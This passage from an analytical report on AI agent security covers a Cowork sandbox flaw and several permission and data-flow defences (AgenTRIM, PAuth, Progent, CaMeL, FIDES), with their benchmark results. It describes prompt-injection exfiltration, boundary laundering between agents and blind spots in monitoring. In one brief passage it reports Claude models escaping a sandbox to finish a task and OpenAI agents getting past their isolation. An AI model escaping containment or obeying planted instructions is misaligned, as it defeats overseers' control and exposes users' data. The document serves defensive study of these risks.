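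A new proxy fixes this by tying each request to the user's session. It intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that VM. A request with an attacker's key now fails, even though it goes to the same allowed address. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's server fetch something on the agent's behalf, which closes a second route.

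Anthropic couldn't make this check on its servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program. Anthropic says it put the proxy inside the VM, but Pluto Security describes it as running on the host. If the proxy is inside the VM, an agent that gains control of the VM could probably get around the identity check, and the outer allowlist would still permit uploads to Anthropic's API. In the cloud version, all traffic passes through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox, where the agent can't reconfigure it.

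The repair also covers only Anthropic's API. Pluto Security found that the proxy doesn't open and inspect traffic to any other destination. For GitHub and the public libraries of Python and JavaScript code, it checks only the name of the site, as Claude Code's proxy normally does. Inspecting that traffic wouldn't be enough to extend the check, because Anthropic knows which Anthropic account a session should use but not which of several GitHub accounts is the right one for a given task.

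CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, wants every action tied to who is acting, what they are doing, which resource it affects and under what conditions. It applies this to the gym-booking agent from the section on OpenClaw, whose permissions limited which part of the website it could call but not whose bookings it could change. Cowork's proxy had the same kind of flaw with accounts. A rule covering all four parts would have prevented both problems, but someone has to write one for each service, which takes far longer than adding a domain name to a list.

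Anthropic also notes that the hypervisor and gVisor held up while its custom proxy failed. Another Cowork flaw fits this pattern. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, Cowork checked only that its VM's disk image existed and had the right version label before starting the VM from it, so another program on the Mac could have altered the contents. The shared disk was also Anthropic's choice, although the escape depended on a flaw in the Linux kernel as well, and Linux is among the most thoroughly tested software.

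### Isolation against monitoring

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff computers to watch for signs of an attack, such as a program that suddenly reads hundreds of files. When their security teams tried Cowork, they found that the virtual machine boundary containing Claude also blocked EDR from monitoring activity inside, so the whole virtual machine appeared as a single process.

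Anthropic responded by letting administrators collect event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. In June 2026, Cowork activity was still missing from Anthropic's audit logs and from the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records. By October, the Compliance API included it. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software still can't monitor activity inside the VM, and cloud sessions run on computers where the customer has no EDR, so companies have to rely on what Anthropic records.

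Those records are least useful for the kind of attack that succeeded against Cowork. Anthropic points out that once a planted instruction has worked, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a log of destinations would have shown only another connection to Anthropic. To be useful, the log would also have to record which account received the file.

Cowork kept detailed logs on the user's computer. Pluto Security found complete transcripts in files that any program on the Mac had permission to read, and some remained after the user had deleted the session. The logs didn't show whether a task had come from the user's phone or the desktop, which an investigator would want to know after a theft.

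A company could ask for a monitoring program inside the VM, but an agent that took over the VM could probably switch it off. Monitoring from outside is safer but shows less. A security team cannot have both a sealed VM and a full live view of it, so buyers should decide what they need to see before they deploy the product.

### Whether any boundary can hold a capable model

All of this assumes that the boundary holds. Some security researchers expect capable models to break out of any container. Schneier (2026) is blunt in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*: "It won't work." He quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, which had tested OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model specialised in security work, against ordinary VMs. The model escaped often enough to convince the firm that an off-the-shelf VM can't contain a modern agent with such skills. Every extra feature, even a display, gives the agent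 more to attack. One of the flaws was in a feature that, according to a maintainer of the affected software, only Windows XP and its server edition ever needed.

One firm ran this trial with a hacking model, which is a different case from an agent that sorts receipts. But Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests also got past their isolation.

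Trail of Bits' results varied by boundary. The same model failed to escape from Firecracker, a hypervisor with few features and a small attack surface, although it did freeze the machine. The firm thought more time might have changed the outcome. It recommends limiting how long an agent runs, starting each task in a clean environment, and restricting the agent's network access and credentials. Cowork's cloud version already does some of this.

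Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison (2026) quotes, points out that agents in separate sandboxes can still influence one another through shared services such as email, chat and documents, a problem that a better hypervisor wouldn't solve.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that engineers drew the boundary in the wrong place, and that the recent failures don't show containment to be impossible. A service shared by several sandboxes belongs inside the checked boundary if it can store data or contact the internet for them. A reference monitor has to check what the service does on an agent's behalf as well as what the agent does directly. Cowork's repair is a small example. The user and the attacker both used Anthropic's API, and the leak stopped once a proxy checked whose account each request would use.

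I find the reply convincing as an account of what went wrong, but much less convincing as a forecast. The paper concedes that such boundaries are difficult to build and validate, particularly around large, general-purpose services. An email system, for example, carries messages between strangers, and nobody has shown how to check everything an agent might do through one while keeping it useful. The reply also assumes that the hypervisor and the monitor work correctly, which Trail of Bits' results call into question. And almost any escape can be explained afterwards as a path that someone forgot to check, so the explanation doesn't help a company know whether it has now found every path.

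James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali have proposed Guillotine, a hypervisor that treats the model as hostile from the start. It would enforce limits in hardware, include emergency fail-safes and have no connection to outside networks (Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). An agent this isolated couldn't do tasks that require outside access, such as answering email.

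## AgenTRIM and PAuth: permissions fitted to each task

A bookkeeping agent that can make payments can pay the wrong person without leaving its virtual machine. Researchers have therefore tried to limit an agent's permissions to what the current request needs. AgenTRIM, from Fujitsu's research laboratories, narrows the set of tools the agent can use at each step. PAuth, from researchers at the University of Washington, Ohio State University and Microsoft, permits only particular actions, such as a single payment of a specific amount to a specific recipient. Both need software to work out what the user wants from an ordinary sentence, which is the hardest and least tested part of the job.

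### Why a fixed role is too broad

Organisations usually grant permissions by role. A bookkeeper's role might cover reading invoices, checking balances, and paying and emailing suppliers. The organisation relies on the bookkeeper to use each permission only when the work calls for it. It can't rely on an agent in the same way, because an instruction hidden in an invoice could lead the agent to make a payment when the user asked only for a summary.

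Rewriting the role doesn't help much. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy loose enough to allow every task won't stop attacks, and one written for a single task blocks actions that other tasks need.

A platform can narrow the bookkeeping agent's permissions at five levels:

- Visible tools: for a summary, the agent gets the tool that reads invoices but not the one that makes payments.
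- Individual calls: the agent has the payment tool, but something checks each use of it.
- Arguments, the details filled in for a call: the payment must go to a particular supplier for a particular amount.
- Returned data: the accounting system hands over one invoice, not the whole ledger.
- Delegation: a helper agent that reads invoices gets no permission to pay them.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) hold in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that in a well-built system, authority only shrinks as it passes from a person to an agent and then to the agent's helpers.

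AgenTRIM restricts which tools an agent can see and which individual calls it can make, while PAuth restricts calls and their arguments. Neither does much to control the data those calls return. CaMeL, covered in the next section, tracks data after the agent receives it.

### AgentDojo, the usual test

Most of this research uses the same benchmark, *AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti and colleagues. It contains 97 realistic tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel service and the messaging app Slack. Each of its 629 security test cases pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The benchmark places the attacker's text where outside material would normally appear, such as the body of an email, and then runs the agent.

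Afterwards, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether, for example, money has moved. This avoids relying on a language model to grade the result (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). Researchers usually report three scores. Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, utility under attack is the same share with the attacker's text present, and attack success is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

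*AgentDojo* described its attacks as relatively simple. A good score shows that a defence withstood a known set of attacks, but it is little evidence that the defence would withstand an attacker who has studied it. The tasks are also tidier than real work. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a newer benchmark called AgentDyn has longer tasks in which outsiders' instructions are sometimes helpful. Those tasks are a harder test for task-limited permissions, because a defence can't just refuse everything the user didn't mention.

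### AgenTRIM checks the tools, then rations them

Before deployment, AgenTRIM builds an inventory of the agent's tools. It reads the agent's code to list the tools the agent might have and writes a prompt to trigger each one. It then runs the agent in a controlled environment, checks the record of what ran, and rewrites each tool's description based on what the tool did. Finally, a language model labels tools that make lasting changes as high-risk and read-only tools as low-risk.

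*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 agents assembled from a pool of 20 tools. The inventory found 99.7% of the tools and listed none that weren't there. It did much worse when the code was incomplete. When the researchers hid 10 of the 20 tools from the code analysis, an extra search for missing tools raised the share found only from 50% to 60%. If the search started with a list of tools to look for, it found at least 93%, but an operator who has such a list already knows most of what the inventory is meant to find.

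A tool's maker can fill its description with advertising, so that agents choose it over equivalent tools, or with hidden instructions to call other tools. After AgenTRIM rewrote the descriptions, attacks with hidden instructions stopped working, and the advertised tools lost most of their advantage. An operator would have to repeat the check whenever a tool changed.

AgenTRIM checks which tools the agent proposes to use next. If all are low-risk, every low-risk tool stays available. If all are high-risk, the agent gets only those tools. If the proposal mixes the two, the agent gets the low-risk tools and has to propose the high-risk ones again later. A second language model, the judge, then approves or rejects each high-risk call. The judge receives a short summary of the task's progress, but not the agent's reasoning. For example, if the user asked for a summary of invoices and the agent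 proposes a payment, the judge should reject it.

The table compares AgenTRIM with an unprotected agent and the four defences that come with AgentDojo. All six used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and faced AgentDojo's most effective attack.

| Defence | Utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 60.4% | 24.3% |
| Choosing the tools once, at the start | 62.8% | 56.9% | 4.6% |
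| Detecting injected text | 40.6% | 26.8% | 5.0% |
| Marking off outside text | 69.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| Repeating the user's request | 78.5% | 70.5% | 11.9% |
| AgenTRIM | 77.1% | 69.2% | 2.3% |

AgenTRIM has the lowest attack success rate, and agents complete more tasks with it than without it. Its progress summaries probably explain the gain, because unprotected agents often called the same tool repeatedly, and removing the summaries significantly reduced task completion. Repeating the user's request improved task completion slightly more but stopped far fewer attacks. AgenTRIM roughly doubles the cost of a task and raises the average time from 4.9 to 8.8 seconds.

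Most of the attacks that still succeeded came from one injection, which told the agent to visit a web page. It worked about half the time in the Slack tasks, because opening a page counts as reading and never reaches the judge. Reading can still leak data, since a web address can carry stolen text to whoever runs the site. Betser and colleagues suggest that organisations with sensitive records label some reading tools as high-risk. But in their tests, labelling every tool as high-risk made the agent much less useful.

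AgenTRIM also depends on its judge more than the phrase "least-privilege tool access" suggests. If a planted instruction makes the agent propose only a payment, the filtering rule gives it the payment tool, because it asked for no other tool. Only the judge, which is a language model, can then stop the payment. Its summary draws partly on what the tools returned, which may include the attacker's text. None of the published attacks targets that summary, so the 2.3% could be much higher against someone who knows how AgenTRIM works.

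Betser and colleagues also rank AgenTRIM above CaMeL, Progent and other research systems, but they took those systems' results from other papers. The starting points differ too much for a fair ranking, because attacks succeeded 24.3% of the time against the unprotected agent in AgenTRIM's tests and 39.9% of the time against the one in Progent's.

### PAuth turns the request into the permission

An app's permission to use a web service usually covers a kind of action, such as making transfers. OAuth is the standard behind most such permissions. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that finer permissions, such as "transfers up to $500", don't solve the problem. An agent told to pay $100 shouldn't be able to pay $499, and sometimes nobody knows the right amount until the task is under way.

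In PAuth, the request itself serves as the permission, and the services that receive the agent's calls enforce it:

1. The user signs the text of the request, and the platform sends it to the services the agent is connected to.
2. Each service's own language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the program still breaks the rules of that form after two retries, the service authorises nothing.
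3. Ordinary software works out from the program which calls the service should expect, with what arguments and under what conditions. Sharma and colleagues call the result a natural-language slice.
4. When the agent makes a call, the service compares it with the slice. A matching call goes through without a prompt. For any other call, the service asks the user.

Suppose the user writes, "If the balance of my Citi credit card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." Under PAuth, Chase will accept a transfer only if the recipient is Citi, the balance is above $1,000 and the amount is a quarter of the balance. Chase doesn't know the balance, so Citi signs the figure and the agent passes it to Chase. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 and queries one of $301. The agent can't change the balance without invalidating Citi's signature, so the check works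 even if an attacker completely controls the agent. AgenTRIM, by contrast, has to run around an agent that no attacker has taken over.

The same approach can work for the bookkeeping agent. The user tells it, "Pay invoice 17, 240 euros, to supplier X," and gives it X's account number. With a general payment permission, the bank checks only that the agent may make transfers. If the permission is limited to this task, the bank also checks that the transfer matches the details the user gave.

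| What the agent tries to do | General permission | Task-limited permission |
|---|---|---|
| Pay X €240 for invoice 17 | Goes through | Goes through |
| Pay X €2,400 after misreading the amount | Goes through | Bank asks the user |
| Pay €240 to a stranger because of planted text | Goes through | Bank asks the user |
| Pay supplier Y as well, because that invoice is also due | Goes through | Bank asks the user |
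| Pay X €240 a second time | Goes through | Depends on the bank |

The same task-limited permission rule covers honest errors, attacks and overeager agents, but it does not cover the duplicate payment. Sharma and colleagues say that no permission should remain after the task, but the check they describe only looks for a matching rule and does not remove that rule once it has been used. They also leave it to each service to stop an agent from replaying an approved call from another session. A bank could prevent the duplicate by refusing a second payment with the same reference.

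To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench from AgentDojo's tasks and a few new shopping tasks. PAuth let the agent complete all 100 tasks without interrupting the user. A user who had to approve every call would have faced many prompts, because 44 of the tasks need at least three calls. PAuth also flagged all 634 calls in which the researchers had changed an amount or a recipient, used the wrong tool or skipped a condition. Translating a request cost between $0.002 and $0.038.

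The perfect score applies to tasks that the researchers had reworded where necessary. With the original wording, PAuth asked the user a question in 29 of the 100 tasks, because the request left something out or referred to a file. When PAuth "blocks" a call, it asks the user whether to allow it, so an inattentive user can still let it through. Questions such as "do you want to transfer $301 to this account?" are easier to judge than a shell command, but the Claude Code experiment with dangerous commands is a reason to test PAuth with real users.

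PAuth also takes away some of the user's privacy, because each service has to read the whole request to determine which actions to expect. If the invoice comes from a clinic and the task also involves sending an email, the mail provider learns about the payment to the clinic.

### Progent writes the rules down

Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and limits its arguments, for example by allowing Slack messages only to the user "alice". Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The check runs in a module between the agent and its tools, so web services don't have to change. A person can write the rules, but normally a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the task proceeds.

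Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to Slack, so the model that writes the rules proposes new ones for reading email and posting. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the model might follow it and propose a rule for sending email.

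Progent guards against this with an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether a set of logical conditions can be met. The solver determines whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones didn't. If so, someone has to approve the change. Otherwise, it takes effect immediately. Christodorescu and colleagues had called for policy languages that allow this kind of comparison.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of the changes to the rules needed approval. One version of Progent drafts rules for each request, so it doesn't fit Sharma and colleagues' classification of Progent as a system whose policies exist before the task begins. The more important difference is that PAuth can check an amount that another service calculated, using a signature to prove its source, while Progent compares arguments with fixed values and patterns.

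### Translating a sentence into a policy

PAuth and Progent are only as good as their translation of the user's words into rules.

Many requests don't contain enough information for a precise policy. For example, "Pay supplier X's invoice" is ambiguous if two invoices are outstanding. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that the request is already clear. They suggest that the agent restate the task and ask the user to confirm it. For their benchmark, they changed "update my rent payment" to a request that gave the new amount, 1,200. Real users may not know the amount, and looking up such details is often why they use an agent.

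Attackers can also exploit the agent's lookups. Suppose the user doesn't supply X's account number because it is printed on the invoice. PAuth can't predict a value the agent reads from a file, so the bank will ask about the payment. To avoid the interruption, the agent may rewrite the request with the number filled in and highlighted, and ask the user to sign that. If a fraudster has altered the invoice, the user will probably sign a request that contains the fraudster's account number, and PAuth will then enforce exactly that payment. Sharma and colleagues say PAuth has to trust the user to review every task carefully. The bank could make this safer by comparing the number with the one it last used for X.

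A user can also submit a harmful request without understanding it, as the Anthropic employee did when running a colleague's prompt. PAuth would treat all of the pasted text as the user's wishes.

Sharma and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they say that nobody can inject instructions into the translating model, because it has no access to outside data. The model also receives the definitions of the tools on every connected service, which in MCP normally include descriptions written by the tool's maker. AgenTRIM's tests showed that instructions hidden in such descriptions can work well. A bank that used PAuth would be wise to clean the descriptions first, much as AgenTRIM does.

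Even without an attacker, the model may write the wrong rules. Sharma and colleagues argue that such mistakes are nearly always safe, because a faulty rule is very unlikely to match an attacker's account number by chance. This argument works for account numbers but doesn't cover missing conditions. If the user writes, "Pay invoice 17 once the goods arrive," and the model leaves out the condition, the bank will accept a payment to the right supplier before the goods arrive. Two of the researchers checked all 100 translations by hand and found no mistakes, but the 95% confidence interval for the error rate on similar tasks still extends to about 3%, and the rate could be higher on messier tasks.

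Progent's solver doesn't address this, because it compares each set of rules with the previous set rather than with what the user wanted. It therefore can't detect that the first set is too broad. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and because a model that updates the rules has to recognise malicious instructions in what the tools return. The solver addresses the second problem only if the person who approves a change can tell Alice's instructions from a stranger's when both arrived by email.

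### What would count as a correct policy?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard called mutual entailment, under which a policy is correct if it allows exactly the actions the user's words allow, in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no precise account of what the words allow. If a language model compares the policy with the user's words, its answer is again only probably correct.

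The paper divides the problem into three parts. First, someone has to define the terms a request relies on, such as which suppliers count as approved. Second, researchers need to find out whether restricting the wording of requests or policies makes the comparison reliable enough to use. Third, a translator should have a limit on how far its policy can deviate from the request, even as the task changes.

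Restricted wording is the most practical of these ideas for routine work. A payment form with fields for the supplier, the amount and the invoice number leaves little to translate. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) takes this further in an experiment where people write and review the permitted actions for each task in advance, and the model can't add to them. That removes the need for translation, but somebody must prepare every task. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that writing comprehensive policies takes a lot of work and that errors in them can open security holes or stop things working. The preparation is probably worthwhile for a company that pays hundreds of similar invoices a month, but a personal assistant that gets a different request every hour would still need a translator.

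The published results also leave out much of what a buyer would want to know. AgentDojo's scores don't show how much unnecessary permission an agent still holds after a defence is applied. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) lists newer tests that come closer to measuring this, including Ajar, which measures the permission a defence leaves open, and AuthBench, which asks models to write the smallest sufficient set of permissions. Buyers would also need to know how often these systems refuse legitimate work outside a benchmark, how many questions a user gets in a week, and how often the user gives the wrong answer.

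Another missing measure is a limit on the combined effect of actions that are harmless individually, which Surapani and colleagues identify as one of the main unsolved problems. For example, a user who approves ten separate requests to pay €240 has authorised €2,400, but a check applied to each request separately will pass all ten.

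## CaMeL: keeping untrusted data from steering the agent

AgenTRIM, PAuth and Progent all check what an agent tries to do after it has read the data for its task. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, changes how the agent makes its plan. The model that plans the task never reads emails, web pages or files, so text planted in them can't change the plan. Ordinary software then tracks each piece of data through the task and checks where it is about to be sent.

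### A program written before any data arrives

An ordinary agent reads each result before it chooses the next step, so text planted in a result can influence that choice. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between a model that has tools but never sees untrusted text and a model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. He called this the dual LLM pattern, and CaMeL builds on it.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL handles a request:

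1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the whole task as a program, in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter hands the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns its answer in a fixed form, such as an email address.
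4. The interpreter stores every value with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

The privileged model handles the data only by name, much as a programmer writes `total = price * quantity` without knowing the price.

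The tags are CaMeL's main addition to Willison's pattern. Splitting the models keeps the steps of the task fixed, but an attacker can still try to corrupt the data used in a correct step, for example by changing the address on an email the user did want to send.

### Sending Bob his document

Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in the meeting notes." The privileged model might write this program, simplified here:

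```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
address  = extract("Bob's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
title    = extract("title of the document Bob asked for", notes, Text)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Each `extract` line calls the quarantined model. Several colleagues can edit the notes, so the interpreter treats them as untrusted, and the tags look like this:

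| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A shared file, untrusted | Everyone at the meeting |
| `address` | The notes, so untrusted | Everyone at the meeting |
| `title` | The notes, so untrusted | Everyone at the meeting |
| `document` | The document store, using an untrusted title | The user and Bob |

The address stays untrusted even after a model extracts it and cleans it up. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of such agents, contains a similar program in which the recipient's address comes from an email and keeps its untrusted label.

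The company also needs a policy for sending email. A reasonable policy allows an email if the user's own words determined both the action and the recipient, or if every recipient is already allowed to read its contents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for tools that send data out.

Suppose someone edits the notes to give a stranger's address as Bob's. The program doesn't change, and the first four lines run normally. The quarantined model returns the stranger's address. At the last line, the interpreter finds that the address came from the notes rather than the user, and that its owner isn't among the document's readers, so it blocks the email.

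If the planted text instead told the agent to delete the notes, nothing would happen, because the program has no line that deletes anything.

However, Bob probably asked for the document because he didn't have access to it. In that case his real address fails the check too, and the interpreter has to block the email or prompt the user, who may not notice a wrong address. The program would be safer if it took Bob's address from a company directory that outsiders can't edit.

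An attacker could also change the title in the notes. If the notes now name a salary list that Bob may not read, the policy stops the email, but if they name an old draft that he may read, he receives that instead.

### What the design guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, state the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent makes only the tool calls in a program that depends on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a branch. The second is that the interpreter enforces the policy on every tool call.

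Neither part relies on a model recognising an attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof about a small agent that handles private notes and a public email. It proves that with CaMeL-style tags, no request to send the notes gets through, however the quarantined model behaves. Claude Code's classifier has no comparable guarantee, only a measured success rate.

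The guarantee holds only if the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, because the privileged model reads both. It also requires an interpreter free of serious bugs and correctly labelled data sources. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore counts the labels, and the software that spreads them, as part of the trusted computing base.

Even then, CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the values are correct. An email can cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary, which the program will then send to the right person.

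Information can also leak despite the tags. If an attacker can see refused requests in full, the refusals may reveal the private notes, according to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless. A program's choices can also leak information. If it emails a supplier "please call me" only when the private notes mention a budget cut, the email's arrival reveals the cut to the supplier, even though the message contains nothing private. Tags that follow data but ignore such choices aren't enough for every program.

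Policies can also be wrong. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it doesn't protect a user who pastes in a stranger's harmful prompt. If two employees are named Bob, the privileged model may write a program for the wrong one.

A smaller weakness is that CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone cuts a computer off from the network. A program without an approval step could spend a long time analysing an alert and then fail. Their extension, CaMeLoT, maps the program's possible paths and checks the whole map before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as "close every ticket you open", which CaMeL can't naturally express. However, it simplifies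 loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

### Agents that instruct other agents

The guarantee covers one agent, but many systems now use a coordinating agent that hands out work to specialised ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a system can fail even when each of its agents runs CaMeL.

In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The coordinator requested the records from a database agent, summarized them, and passed the summary to a notification agent to send. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address. The database agent and the coordinator followed their programs, but the notification agent treated everything from the coordinator as its user's request, including the planted instruction in the summary. Its privileged model read that instruction and wrote a program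 with an extra line that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model can read, and data, which that model can refer to only by name. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions.

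They tested both versions on MultiAgentDojo, which splits AgentDojo's tools among several agents, and ran 949 attacks for each model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
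| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering. Very few attacks succeeded against the newest models even without CaMeL, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them. Flash Lite's low figure probably reflects incompetence more than resistance, since it finished only 28% of its ordinary tasks on this benchmark. CaMeL may still be needed as models improve, because Peters-Gill and colleagues point to large-scale tests in which attackers who adapted their methods beat every frontier model tested.

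### What the fixed plan costs

Writing the whole program in advance is hard because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that unpacks tool results it has never seen. An ordinary agent can look at a result before working out how to use it. CaMeL's developers had added a description of every tool's output format, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to do the same before CaMeL worked acceptably.

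On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate of all five models, by 21.6 percentage points on average. The average drop for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered success rates by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one further point for those two models. The drop therefore seems to shrink as models get better at writing programs.

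These figures measure only the fixed plan, because the researchers ran CaMeL without data policies. A company that added policies would get more protection and probably more refusals. The evaluation also isn't fully independent, since one of its researchers, Ilia Shumailov, worked on CaMeL.

Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from CaMeL and similar systems at up to 30% of task completion on AgentDojo, but they object to the usual comparison. The protected agent has to finish without help, while the undefended agent is scored as if someone were there to approve everything it does. Many real products ask for approval before important actions. A fairer test would count the tasks each agent completes with no approvals, with one, and so on.

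That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to tasks whose steps are in the data. Nobody can write a program in advance for "do everything on the to-do list in Alice's email", because the list could contain anything.

### Labels that spread

CaMeL's tags are a form of information flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and restricts where labelled data may go. The technique dates from the 1970s. Microsoft's version for agents, FIDES, handles some of the tasks that CaMeL can't plan in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels:

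- An integrity label records whether the data is trusted or untrusted. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted.
- A confidentiality label records who may read the data. Anything made from two sources is open only to people who may read both.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of the second label. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, has also written to him. The agent reads both emails and drafts a reply to Marco. The permitted readers of that draft are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. The label prevents an accidental leak that a filter for planted instructions would miss, because neither email contains an attack.

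Such labels are hard to use with language models. Anything in a model's context can affect its answer, and there is no reliable way to tell which parts did, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Once an agent has read one stranger's email, everything it does afterwards must be treated as untrusted, and soon it can't be allowed to do anything important.

FIDES deals with this partly by hiding untrusted results in named variables, as CaMeL does. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the planning model choose steps one at a time. The model can also read a variable's contents, but the agent then counts as having read untrusted text, and the policy restricts its later actions.

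FIDES also allows an exception for very short answers. Suppose a user asks the agent to check the last three emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting. A quarantined model reads the emails and answers only yes or no. The planning model may see that answer because a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and the guests into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar. An attacker could still add a false meeting but couldn't make the agent send a file.

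Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack. The averages weight the four settings equally.

| Setting | No policy | Labels and policy, nothing hidden | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
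| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The advertised 8% gain for FIDES is relative to the agent in the middle column, which has the same policies but no way to hide data. FIDES scores about 34 points lower than an agent with no policy. A stronger model narrows the gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

In return, the number of successful attacks fell from 152 to none. That result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. An operator labelling a real mailbox wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers would use.

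One banking task also shows that a correct label does not guarantee a correct decision. The user had asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Each transaction's description was untrusted and hidden, so the agent went by the amounts, decided that a large payment looked suspicious, and changed the password. The agent broke no rule, and AgentDojo counted the task as a success.

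### Asking about the data instead of the action

FIDES doesn't show its planning model the policies, so the model often triggers them by accident. For example, it may open an untrusted file it didn't need and then be blocked from sending a message. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent on top of FIDES that is given the labels and rules and must justify opening a variable before it does so.

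Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. An agent that reads an emailed to-do list with ten items might then need ten separate approvals. Prudentia can instead show the user the list once, and if the user accepts it, the agent treats it as trusted. One carefully considered approval is probably better than ten routine ones, but a careless approval would now allow all ten actions.

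On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when nobody was available to approve anything, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals. It needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents. But WASP suits this design unusually well, because none of its tasks requires the agent to choose its steps based on a page's content.

### Clicking without looking

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies a fixed plan to computer use, even though the agent normally looks at a new screenshot before each click. The privileged model writes the entire program before any model sees the screen, and includes a branch for each thing the agent might meet. For example, the program might ask a quarantined vision model whether a cookie banner is visible, and close the banner if the answer is yes.

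Such programs are long, averaging 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. About half of each program never ran.

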